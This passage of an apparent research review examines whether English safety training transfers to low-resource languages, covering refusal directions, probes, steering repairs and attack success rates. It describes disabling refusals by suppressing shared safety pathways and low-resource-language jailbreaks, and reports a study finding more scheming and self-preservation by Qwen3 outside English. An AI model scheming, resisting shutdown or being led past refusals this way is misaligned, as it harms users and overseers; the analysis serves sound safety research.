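English DPO alone barely changed the share of safe responses in Swahili, but the consistency loss raised it to 93 percent. For Gemma-2-9B, the share was already 94 percent in Swahili. In Kurdish, it fell from 19 to 17 percent with English DPO and rose to 95 percent with the consistency loss. Bu and colleagues don't report safety results for Yoruba. They included it among the 14 languages in their general knowledge test, but they give only averages for that test.

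The untrained model's starting score of 6 percent safe in Swahili exaggerates the danger. On the harmful prompts from Deng and colleagues' 2023 study, the same model gave unsafe answers to 31 percent of the Swahili requests, not the 94 percent that score implies. Bu and colleagues also trained a version with MPO, Zhao and colleagues' method for making a model prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in English. This version scored only 4 percent safe in Swahili on the first test but gave unsafe answers to just 0.3 percent of the Swahili requests on the second. The first judge probably gave unusable replies low scores, while the second had a separate label for them. On the second test, English DPO lowered the unsafe share in Swahili from 31 to 25 percent, and the consistency loss brought it down to 0.6 percent, which is still a large improvement.

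It is much less clear that the model now recognises harmful Swahili requests. In Bu and colleagues' Swahili example, the trained model replies in English that the question seems to be in Swahili and asks the user to rephrase it. In their Bengali example, it declines in English but fails to recognise the Bengali word for gloves. The researchers note that the model often switches to English in low-resource languages, and that uncertainty about what a prompt means leads it to block harmful ones. This uncertainty would presumably lead it to block harmless prompts too, but they did not test for over-refusal in any of these languages.

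The consistency loss could even encourage this. It rewards the model for giving a prompt and its translation similar vectors, but never penalises it for giving two different prompts similar vectors. Because the safety data consists mainly of harmful requests, a model could do well by mapping nearly every Swahili prompt to the vectors that trigger refusals in English. When the researchers corrupted 30 percent of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, the average share of safe responses stayed at about 96 percent. They take this as a sign that safety is robust to bad translation, but it would also happen if the model were learning to react to the language more than to the request.

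There is some evidence against a complete collapse. Average accuracy on the multilingual knowledge test fell only from 55 to 53 percent with clean translations, though it dropped to 46 percent with corrupted ones. Testing the model on harmless Swahili prompts that resemble the harmful ones would show how well it can still tell the two apart.

English safety training also helped smaller models more. English DPO raised the average safe share in the five lower-resource languages by 22 points in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 14 points in the 3-billion model and 10 points in the 7-billion model. In RefusEU, English-only training also worked better in the smaller model. Bu and colleagues cite earlier findings that small models share more of their internal components between languages, while larger ones develop separate components for each. Small models may also switch to English more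 often, as the 8B model did.

### Training only the shared parts

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the internal machinery that languages share. They looked for units inside a model that contribute strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then linked units in neighbouring layers that fire together or influence one another. They called the resulting chains safety pathways. Some of the links found for English also appeared in other languages.

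To test whether these shared links matter, the researchers replaced the activity of their units with its usual level on harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate outside English rose from 33 to 92 percent on one set of harmful prompts. Doing the same to an equal number of random links changed nothing. So at least in this model, refusals in other languages depend heavily on the same parts of the model as English refusals.

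Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters on the English pathways, less than 1 percent of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success in Swahili fell from 49 to 1 percent on the same prompts and from 38 to 6 percent on Deng and colleagues' prompts. Ordinary SFT lowered it to 17 percent on the first set and did not lower it on the second.

This method does use answers in the target languages, because the researchers translated both the harmful prompts and the correct responses. They also tried it with English examples alone:

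| Model | Test prompts | Untrained (%) | English data only (%) | English and translated data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Deng and colleagues | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Deng and colleagues | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

In Gemma, English data produced most of the safety gain, and translated data added a little. In Qwen, English data seems to have made the model less safe on the second set of prompts, but the two starting figures may have been swapped. Elsewhere in the paper, over a slightly larger set of languages, the untrained Qwen model's figures are 14 percent on AdvBench-x and 28 percent on the second set. If the starting figures were swapped, English data made almost no difference on the second set, and translated data produced nearly all of the gain.

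Miao and colleagues give an approximate formula for why both kinds of data can help. A gradient is the direction in which training pushes a model's parameters. For a single small training step, restricted to the shared pathway:

Change in Swahili loss ≈ −η × (g_E · g_S + α × |g_S|²)

Here g_E and g_S are the gradients from the English and Swahili examples, η is the step size, and α is the weight given to the Swahili examples. The first term is positive if English and Swahili training push the parameters in similar directions. The second term comes from the Swahili examples and helps even if the first is zero. With English data alone, α is zero, so any benefit depends on how closely the two gradients align.

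The researchers also found that the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts resembled the English one more closely in languages with more pretraining text. They suggest that a language with little coverage, such as Nepali, may rely more on its own safety data. Weak coverage would make English data less effective, so the language's own data would be relatively more useful, even if it didn't achieve much in absolute terms. The comprehension explanation might lead one to expect the opposite. Neuwinger and colleagues saw a hint of this greater reliance in Apertus-8B, where the held-out languages Hausa and Zulu did much worse than the African languages included in the safety data.

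However, Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma without any Nepali data, and the attack success rate in Nepali still fell from 14 to 3 percent. Gemma seems to handle Nepali well enough for refusals in other languages to carry over.

The checks for over-refusal used ordinary exam questions and a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Refusals stayed rare on both, although Qwen's rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent on the dangerous-sounding prompts. The exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so they don't test whether the model became too cautious about borderline prompts in Swahili.

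*One Anchor for All* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images as well as text, updating a small set of shared units using only English safety data. Across six languages, attack success in a Qwen model fell from 28 to 8 percent in one test setting and from 18 to 6 percent in the other. In a Gemma model, attack success fell to about 6 percent in both settings, compared with nearly 11 percent for the consistency loss.

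### Matching sentences as a predictor of transfer

If transfer depends on connecting a prompt with its English equivalent, it should work best in languages where a model can match sentences with their English translations. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tested this prediction by using DPO on only English examples to make models less likely to produce toxic text, then measuring toxicity in other languages. Toxicity also fell in those languages, and it fell further where the model was better at picking out the translation of a sentence.

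The paper also offers a reason, based on the model it examined most closely, mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters. The same internal units contributed to toxic text in several languages, so suppressing them through English training had an effect in all of those languages. Miao and colleagues later found something similar for refusals.

Sentence matching is a rough measure of comprehension, so the result gives the comprehension explanation some support. A model that can't match Kamba sentences with English ones should gain little from English safety data. But the study covered only high- and mid-resource languages, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't support others. Avoiding toxic text is also easier than refusing selectively, since the model doesn't have to decide whether to help.

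Oppong and colleagues found that prompts in lower-resource languages connected only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. Within a language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions closely resembled each other, so awkward translation doesn't fully explain the weak link to English. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The consistency training is closer to an experiment, because Bu and colleagues made the representations more alike and refusals then increased, though possibly for the crude reason described above.

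Sentence matching predicts how much a language gains from English data. Whether English data helps more than data in the language itself is a separate question. In Latvian, English and Latvian data worked about equally well. For Kamba, where matching is probably very poor, the nearest evidence is still the 2024 LLaMA-2 experiment. In that experiment, Kamba examples didn't help in Kamba, and English examples barely helped the low-resource group as a whole.

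## Whether models recognise harm but fail to refuse

The third premise is that safety training fails in languages like Kamba because the model understands them poorly. If so, when the model fails to refuse a harmful request in such a language, it should also have failed to recognise the harm. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. If these differ even when the model doesn't refuse, it had some information about the harm but didn't act on it. That would weaken the case for more pretraining text as a remedy.

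### How researchers measure harm recognition

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. Aziz and colleagues took the activations at the prompt's last token and averaged them separately over harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives the harmfulness direction:

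v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A new prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its activations h(x) with this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, −2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. This is much closer to the harmful average's score of 4.6 than to the harmless average's −0.4, so the prompt looks harmful.

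Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to summarise how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in a language drops by the same amount.

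### Harmful prompts that still rank highest

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten pooled high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages they studied. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in the low-resource ones. The drop was smallest in Gemma (94.5 to 70.3 percent) and much larger in Qwen (85.6 to 28.8) and Llama (83.5 to 32.5). In the low-resource languages, the models refused only about 10 percent of harmless prompts on average, although Qwen refused 40 percent of those in Yoruba.

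The scores still separated the two classes, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases. Suppressing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, and strengthening it restored refusals in many low-resource settings.

Harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models normally refuse. The invented scores below show how this can happen with a model that refuses any prompt scoring above 5.

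| Invented language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Shifted language | 3, 4, 6 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| Blurred language | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

In the shifted language, every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so lowering the threshold to 2 would make the model refuse all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. A few labelled examples would be enough to find that threshold. In the blurred language, any threshold low enough for the model to refuse all three harmful prompts would also make it refuse two of the harmless ones. The model would have to learn to tell the prompts apart, as it would under the comprehension explanation.

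### A repair with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues then tested whether resetting the threshold restores refusals. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations for 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of the ten high-resource languages, plus 32 of each kind in the target language. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses the classifier to check each prompt while the chatbot runs. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the method pushes the activations along the harmfulness direction. Otherwise, it steers the model away from refusing.

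The table gives refusal selectivity, in points, before and after the repair.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13.9 → 46.2 | 85.2 → 93.1 | 37.8 → 52.3 |
| Amharic | −1.0 → 21.8 | 58.3 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 23.9 |
| Burmese | 21.1 → 40.2 | 51.1 → 79.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| Khmer | 24.1 → 58.7 | 68.9 → 82.7 | 39.6 → 53.4 |
| Sinhala | 29.8 → 49.1 | 61.2 → 82.2 | 36.1 → 56.2 |
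| Yoruba | 3.7 → 38.6 | 36.2 → 64.8 | 11.0 → 23.5 |
| Average | 15.3 → 42.4 | 60.1 → 79.6 | 26.6 → 41.5 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 percent.

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without the 64 target-language examples. With high-resource data alone, average selectivity reached 38.6 points in Qwen and 75.6 in Gemma. In Llama, by contrast, high-resource data alone lowered selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 points, and adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5.

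The repair worked badly in some cases. Qwen still refused only about a third of harmful prompts in Amharic, as did Llama in Amharic and Yoruba. In Yoruba, Qwen came to refuse 87 percent of harmful prompts but also 49 percent of harmless ones. In Sinhala, its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 12 to 26 percent.

The reasons for the remaining failures differed by model. Gemma still failed to refuse 9 percent of harmful prompts, and in 94 percent of those cases the classifier had not detected the harm. Qwen failed to refuse 37 percent, but in 68 percent of those cases the classifier had detected the harm and the push toward refusal didn't work. Llama failed to refuse 52 percent, split about evenly between the two causes. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic. The classifier correctly labelled 84 percent of the harmful prompts, but more than half of all harmful prompts were correctly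 labelled and still not refused.

The scoring doesn't show that Qwen recognises harmful Amharic requests and helps anyway, because the judge counted garbled replies as failures to refuse. Many of Qwen's failures could therefore be gibberish, as in the Hausa study. The people who checked 600 replies for the researchers agreed with the judge 92.5 percent of the time, but they only had to say whether each reply was a refusal.

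### How much data recognition saves

When a model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests internally, very little target-language data can be enough. One or two examples of each kind often improved the classifier noticeably, whereas the Hausa study fine-tuned on 10,000 examples.

The extra examples may not need to come from the language being tested. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 was 0.912 when they did and 0.908 when they came from a different low-resource language. The drop was larger for Qwen (0.843 to 0.792) and largest for Llama (0.804 to 0.628).

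These results don't show that fine-tuning on 64 examples would work as well. The repair gets most of its information from 4,000 prompts in high-resource languages, and it requires altering the model's activations as it runs. Its success also depends heavily on the steering method. Aziz and colleagues tested two earlier methods on the same data. One had an average selectivity of 33.6 points, about the same as the unmodified models' 34.0. The other had 6.8, because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

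### Weak signals and blurred classes

Oppong and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in another language. For Twi, the formula is:

Retained share (%) = 100 × (r_English · r_Twi) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

Here r is the harmful average minus the harmless average, not scaled to length 1. English scores 100 by definition. The researchers tabulated three models in four languages, and the retained share was below 10 percent in every combination except Llama in Swahili, where it was 27 percent. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

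A language with a low retained share can still have a high AUC, because the retained share measures the gap between the class averages, not how often the classes overlap. If the averages are 10 points apart in English and 1 point apart in Twi, the retained share is 10 percent. If Twi scores within each class also follow a bell curve, the AUC is above 0.99 when the standard deviation is 0.25, but 0.64 when it is 2.

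That explanation is incomplete. For literal translations, the retained share was negative in six of the 12 combinations, including Qwen in Swahili and in Amharic. A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally push the AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance for Qwen in those two languages, so the results conflict.

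Differences in method are the most likely reason. Oppong and colleagues used different prompts and an English-only direction, and their main figures come from layer 16 in every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer separately for each model, using layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the models split Amharic words into so many fragments that the Amharic measurements may be distorted.

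Aziz and colleagues set out to test an earlier view. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) compared 14 languages and argued that refusals fail outside English because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly there. The prompts that the models failed to refuse lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. According to Aziz and colleagues, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) took a similar position, and both teams attribute the overlap to weaker understanding.

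Wang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance to prompts of its own class and b is the average distance to prompts of the other class. The prompt's score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), which is near 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Ivanova later repeated the analysis in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama rows below come from Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, and the Qwen rows come from Ivanova's.

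| Model | Language | Harmful prompts not refused (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 1.9 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 3.5 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Thai | 10.0 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 11.9 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
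| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Ivanova's results fit the idea of blurred classes well, but the Llama results don't. By silhouette score, Llama separated the classes better in Yoruba than in German, yet it refused 96 percent of harmful prompts in German and 17 percent in Yoruba. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts sit in a compact cluster that is still poorly separated, which raises the score. If so, the silhouette score can't support their argument for Yoruba.

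Low silhouette scores are also compatible with a high AUC. The silhouette score uses distances across all the activations, which mostly reflect things like topic and length. Two harmful prompts about different topics can be far apart even if both score high on the harmfulness direction.

Ivanova found signs of a usable signal even in her worst languages. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. Refusals of harmless prompts may also have risen, since these figures don't cover them. She measured separation at layer 30, but the Bashkir signal matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. Checking only one layer, chosen because it works in English, can therefore miss a signal at another layer.

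### What a high AUC can rest on

A model's activations can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even if the model doesn't understand the requests. The harmless prompts that Aziz and colleagues used are everyday instructions on unrelated subjects, so recognising only the word *bomu* (bomb) in a Swahili request would be a strong hint. Prompt length is a cruder cue, but it helps too. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) ranked a similar mixture of English prompts by length alone and got an AUC of 0.69.

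Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on two other sets of harmful prompts to see whether the results depended on the original wording. Native speakers translated the first set for Deng and colleagues in 2023. The second, IndoSafety, covers Indonesian and related languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, and includes locally written prompts on topics such as religious and ethnic tension. The best Gemma classifier averaged 93 percent accuracy on the first set and 90 percent on the second, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. The best Llama classifier reached only 71 percent on IndoSafety.

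These tests address the concern that the direction picks up quirks of machine-translated English prompts, but it could still reflect differences in topic, because the harmless prompts still came from the original collection of everyday instructions. The classifiers also did worst on subtler harms, such as privacy leaks and misleading information. Requests involving these harms contain fewer obviously dangerous words than requests about weapons, so the classifiers would do worse on them if the signal depended partly on vocabulary.

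*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that such classifiers can detect more than the wording of a prompt. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on prompts from an outside source with independent labels. Classifiers that used the model's activations reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89, against 0.61 for one that used only the words. But this test did not assess low-resource languages. When Li and colleagues mixed English with other languages in the same prompt, scores were close to chance for Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and also for the English comparison. The low English score suggests a problem with the test, or with how well the classifiers transfer, more than a failure by the model to understand Swahili.

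In the original version of one experiment in the same work, item numbers in the prompts accidentally correlated with the labels, so a classifier could have used them as a shortcut. Li and colleagues corrected this in a later study. They also found that recognising a harmful request and predicting the model's response are separate tasks. In one example, Llama's activations scored 0.998 for a harmful request but 0.069 for an unsafe reply, and Llama refused.

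### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda tested the topic objection directly in nine languages besides English. Their first comparison paired harmful requests with everyday instructions, much as Aziz and colleagues had done. Their second used XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Prompt length alone barely distinguishes safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest (AUC 0.53). They trained each classifier only on English activations and applied it to translated prompts.

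| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, everyday instructions | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

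The near-perfect AUCs with everyday instructions are therefore weak evidence that a model understands Amharic. With look-alike prompts in Amharic, the classifier does barely better than chance. In Swahili and Telugu, it does clearly better than chance but far worse than in French.

Balani and Panda conclude that harm recognition itself degrades in these languages, which goes a bit too far. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts changed between the two comparisons, so the drop may not be due to the look-alikes alone. Translation could also damage prompts that depend on a double meaning. The researchers checked this by translating the prompts back into English, and Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese came out about equally well. Yet the AUC in Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Telugu, though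 it may matter in Amharic, which had the worst translations.

Word fragmentation is harder to rule out. After the researchers controlled for fragmentation and translation quality, the link between a language's resource level and the drop was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate the two causes.

The classifiers were also trained only on English, at the layer that worked best in English. A low AUC therefore shows that the English pattern doesn't carry over to Amharic, but the model could still have an Amharic pattern of its own. Ivanova's results from other layers are a reason to be careful about ruling that out.

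*Minionese* comes closer to settling this because it trains a separate classifier in each of 18 languages. It builds 385 pairs of prompts in which the harmless prompt keeps the structure and length of the harmful one, for example by replacing a letter that incites violence with one that encourages peace. In Llama, Qwen and Aya models, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 in languages down to the level of Hindi and Swahili, although the models often failed to refuse harmful prompts there. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the later layers.

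In Swahili, models seem to recognise the difference between harmful requests and very similar harmless ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, the high AUC when harmful requests are compared with everyday instructions may mostly reflect differences in topic. However, machine translation could have erased the few words that distinguish a harmful request from its harmless counterpart, and this risk is greatest in Yoruba and Zulu.

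*Minionese* also looked for cases in which the harm signal was strong and only the refusal signal was missing, and found none in any of the three models. Usually both signals were weakened. This complicates the idea that models recognise harm well and merely fail to refuse. For the lowest-resource languages, the paper recommends improving harm detection, because adjusting refusals would not be enough.

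### Knowledge scores close to guessing

Another result from Aziz and colleagues suggests that their models barely understood these languages. On translated exam questions, where guessing scores about 25 percent, the unmodified models scored between 23.0 and 34.5 percent in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. If those scores reflect comprehension, the models were separating harmful from harmless prompts in languages they could hardly read, and a high AUC would not be evidence of understanding.

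Gemma's Swahili results make this hard to believe. It scored 28.9 percent on the exam questions, which suggests it knew about 5 percent of the answers after the usual correction for guessing. Yet it refused 86.2 percent of the harmful Swahili prompts and only 1.0 percent of the harmless ones. Spotting dangerous words could explain part of that difference, since the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, but it is unlikely to explain such accurate behaviour if the model reads almost no Swahili.

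Llama's results on two tests allow a more direct check. The model scored 34.5 percent on the Swahili exam questions, or about 13 percent after correcting for guessing, but it captured the goal of 76 percent of the harmful Swahili requests in Nawal and colleagues' summarising test. The exam is weak evidence for or against comprehension, because it also tests knowledge and Aziz and colleagues give no English scores for comparison. They used it only to check that their repair did no damage.

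Nawal and colleagues also asked four commercial models to fetch web pages, some for harmful purposes and some for harmless summaries. The models fetched the page for about 95 percent of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39 percent in English to 73 percent in Igbo.

In the summarising test, these models captured the goal of about three quarters of the Igbo requests. If they fetched the page for every request they didn't understand, and for the rest at their English rate of 39 percent, the overall rate would be about 54 percent (0.75 × 39 + 25). Weak comprehension could therefore account for some of the rise to 73 percent, but probably not all of it, assuming the requests they understood were otherwise typical.

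The third premise therefore looks wrong for Swahili in several small open models and for Igbo in commercial ones, where much of the failure occurs even though the model understands the request. It remains plausible for small models in Yoruba, Zulu and perhaps Amharic. If look-alike prompts overlap in those models, resetting a threshold can't separate them, whether it uses 64 examples or 10,000.

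## Whether more pretraining text makes safety data work

If the fourth premise is right, safety examples in a language will work better once a model has been pretrained on more text in that language. To test this, researchers need to train models on different amounts of text in the language, give them the same safety data, and compare how much each improves. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, but the extra text was in the wrong languages to test this premise.

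### A test with the wrong languages

In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) built the translation model ALMA by training LLaMA-2 on more text in several languages. Shen and colleagues gave ALMA the same ten-language SFT they had given LLaMA-2. The last two columns are calculated from the two rates Shen and colleagues published.

| Model after SFT | Languages | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 |
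|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Low-resource | 70.6 | 28.2 | 20 | 8 |
| ALMA | Low-resource | 68.2 | 29.8 | 20 | 9 |
| LLaMA-2 | High-resource | 57.4 | 37.8 | 22 | 16 |
| ALMA | High-resource | 55.0 | 40.0 | 22 | 18 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that adding text in low-resource languages to pretraining helps somewhat. But the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, and the number of harmful answers didn't fall in either. If they used about 500 prompts per language, chance alone could move each group's harmful rate by four or five points.

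The larger problem is that the text added in ALMA's training contained no Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian or Urdu, the five low-resource languages in the test. Shen and colleagues write that the training included low-resource languages because ALMA's developers used Flores-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages, but the added text was only in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English.

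Flores-200 doesn't change this. Xu and colleagues used it with other human translations in a second stage of training, and report about 58,000 sentence pairs across all languages. Their pairs for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian add up to 58,702, which accounts for the whole total and leaves none for Hausa or Igbo. Shen and colleagues also tested ALMA-7B-Pretrain, which had only the first stage of training, on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, according to the developers' description reproduced on Replicate's *alma-7b* page.

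So the low-resource group got no extra exposure, while the high-resource group got some, since English and Chinese made up about 36 percent of the added text. The two groups still improved equally. If the improvement is real, it probably came from something general about the extra training, and it is almost no evidence for or against the fourth premise.

Icelandic would have been a much better test language, because LLaMA-2 handled it badly before the extra training. Xu and colleagues measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that agrees fairly well with human ratings and reaches the mid-80s for the best systems they tested. LLaMA-2 initially scored 63 from Icelandic into English and 44 from English into Icelandic. After the first stage of training, which used plain Icelandic text but no translations, it scored 84 in both directions.

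A small amount of text may be enough for this. In another comparison, where all the models also trained on human translations, one with no added plain text scored 69 when translating from Icelandic into English. One trained on a billion tokens of plain text, of which only about 80 million would have been Icelandic, scored 85.

Shen and colleagues could therefore have given LLaMA-2 and ALMA the same Icelandic safety examples and checked whether ALMA learned more from them. X ALMA, a later model from some of ALMA's developers, would allow a similar test in Urdu. Its Hugging Face page lists 50 supported languages, including Urdu but none of the other four low-resource languages from the 2024 experiment.

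### What released models can show

Another approach is to compare finished models whose developers used different amounts of multilingual text. Before doing any training of their own, Neuwinger and colleagues tested several leading open models on harmful prompts in English and in translation. The table shows attack success on HarmBench (60 languages) and WildGuard (44 languages), and over-refusal on the harmless counterparts of the HarmBench prompts.

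| Model | HarmBench, English (%) | HarmBench, translated (%) | WildGuard, English (%) | WildGuard, translated (%) | Over-refusal, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
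| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |

Pretraining exposure alone does not explain how safe these models are outside English. Apertus's Swiss developers took about 40 percent of its pretraining text from languages other than English, an unusually large share, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on mostly English text. Yet both Apertus models gave harmful answers to more than 10 percent of the translated prompts, and GPT-OSS did so for fewer than 1 percent. Olmo, also trained mostly on English, fits the comprehension explanation, with no harmful answers on the English HarmBench prompts and 13.7 percent in translation. Llama gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation on both prompt sets.

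These comparisons can't isolate the effect of exposure, because the models also differ in size, safety data and how readily they refuse prompts in general. GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the harmless prompts, so some of its safety comes from refusing too readily. Qwen3.5 had low attack success with little over-refusal on HarmBench, but it refused 17 percent of the harmless WildGuard prompts. Alibaba doesn't publish a full breakdown of the languages in its pretraining text. Qwen3.5 may have been trained on more text in these languages, better safety data in them, or both.

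Neuwinger and colleagues' training experiments offer a slightly fairer comparison, because the safety data came from one source. After SFT and DPO, Apertus-8B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Olmo-3-7B and also gave fewer harmful answers. The fourth premise predicts this, since Apertus was pretrained on far more non-English text. But Apertus also trained on the full mixture of examples, while Olmo trained on a sample of it. Llama-3.1-8B, which was also pretrained mostly on English, trained on the same sample as Olmo and did about as well as Apertus.

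Single languages don't clear this up, since Olmo refused far more harmless prompts than Apertus in Swahili but fewer in Yoruba.

### Pretraining coverage and scheming

In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between pretraining exposure to a language and scheming, a different kind of bad behaviour in which a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. They used Petri, a framework in which one language model runs scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from the tested model and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for behaviours such as deception. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages and averaged the scores over five behaviours.

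The averages were 2.06 in Chinese and 2.08 in English, compared with 2.63 in Spanish, 2.64 in Arabic, 2.65 in Portuguese and 3.16 in Vietnamese. The last four languages, which Truong and colleagues assume had less coverage, scored 34 percent higher on average, or about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale.

More than half of that difference comes from one behaviour, self-preservation, on which Vietnamese scored 4.4 and Spanish 3.4. Arabic scored 1.0, the lowest possible score, as did English and Chinese. Without this behaviour, the difference between the groups falls from 34 to 18 percent. The self-preservation scores are all close to multiples of 0.2, so they could be averages over as few as five scenarios.

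The study is weak evidence about exposure for other reasons too. Truong and colleagues didn't know the mixture of languages in Qwen3's pretraining text, so they inferred from reports on related Qwen models that English and Chinese dominate it. They couldn't rank the other four languages, so they put them in one group. Spanish and Portuguese are well-resourced by most definitions, and the researchers judged Qwen3 capable of reasoning in all six languages. Weak comprehension is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores.

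They suggest that the other languages may have received a weaker safety signal because safety training concentrated on English and Chinese. This is closer to the rival explanation than to the claim that pretraining is the bottleneck.

### Adding text to a finished chatbot

Developers often adapt an existing chatbot to a new language by training it on more text in that language. This could provide a before-and-after test of whether more text makes safety data work, but the closest study doesn't measure refusals.

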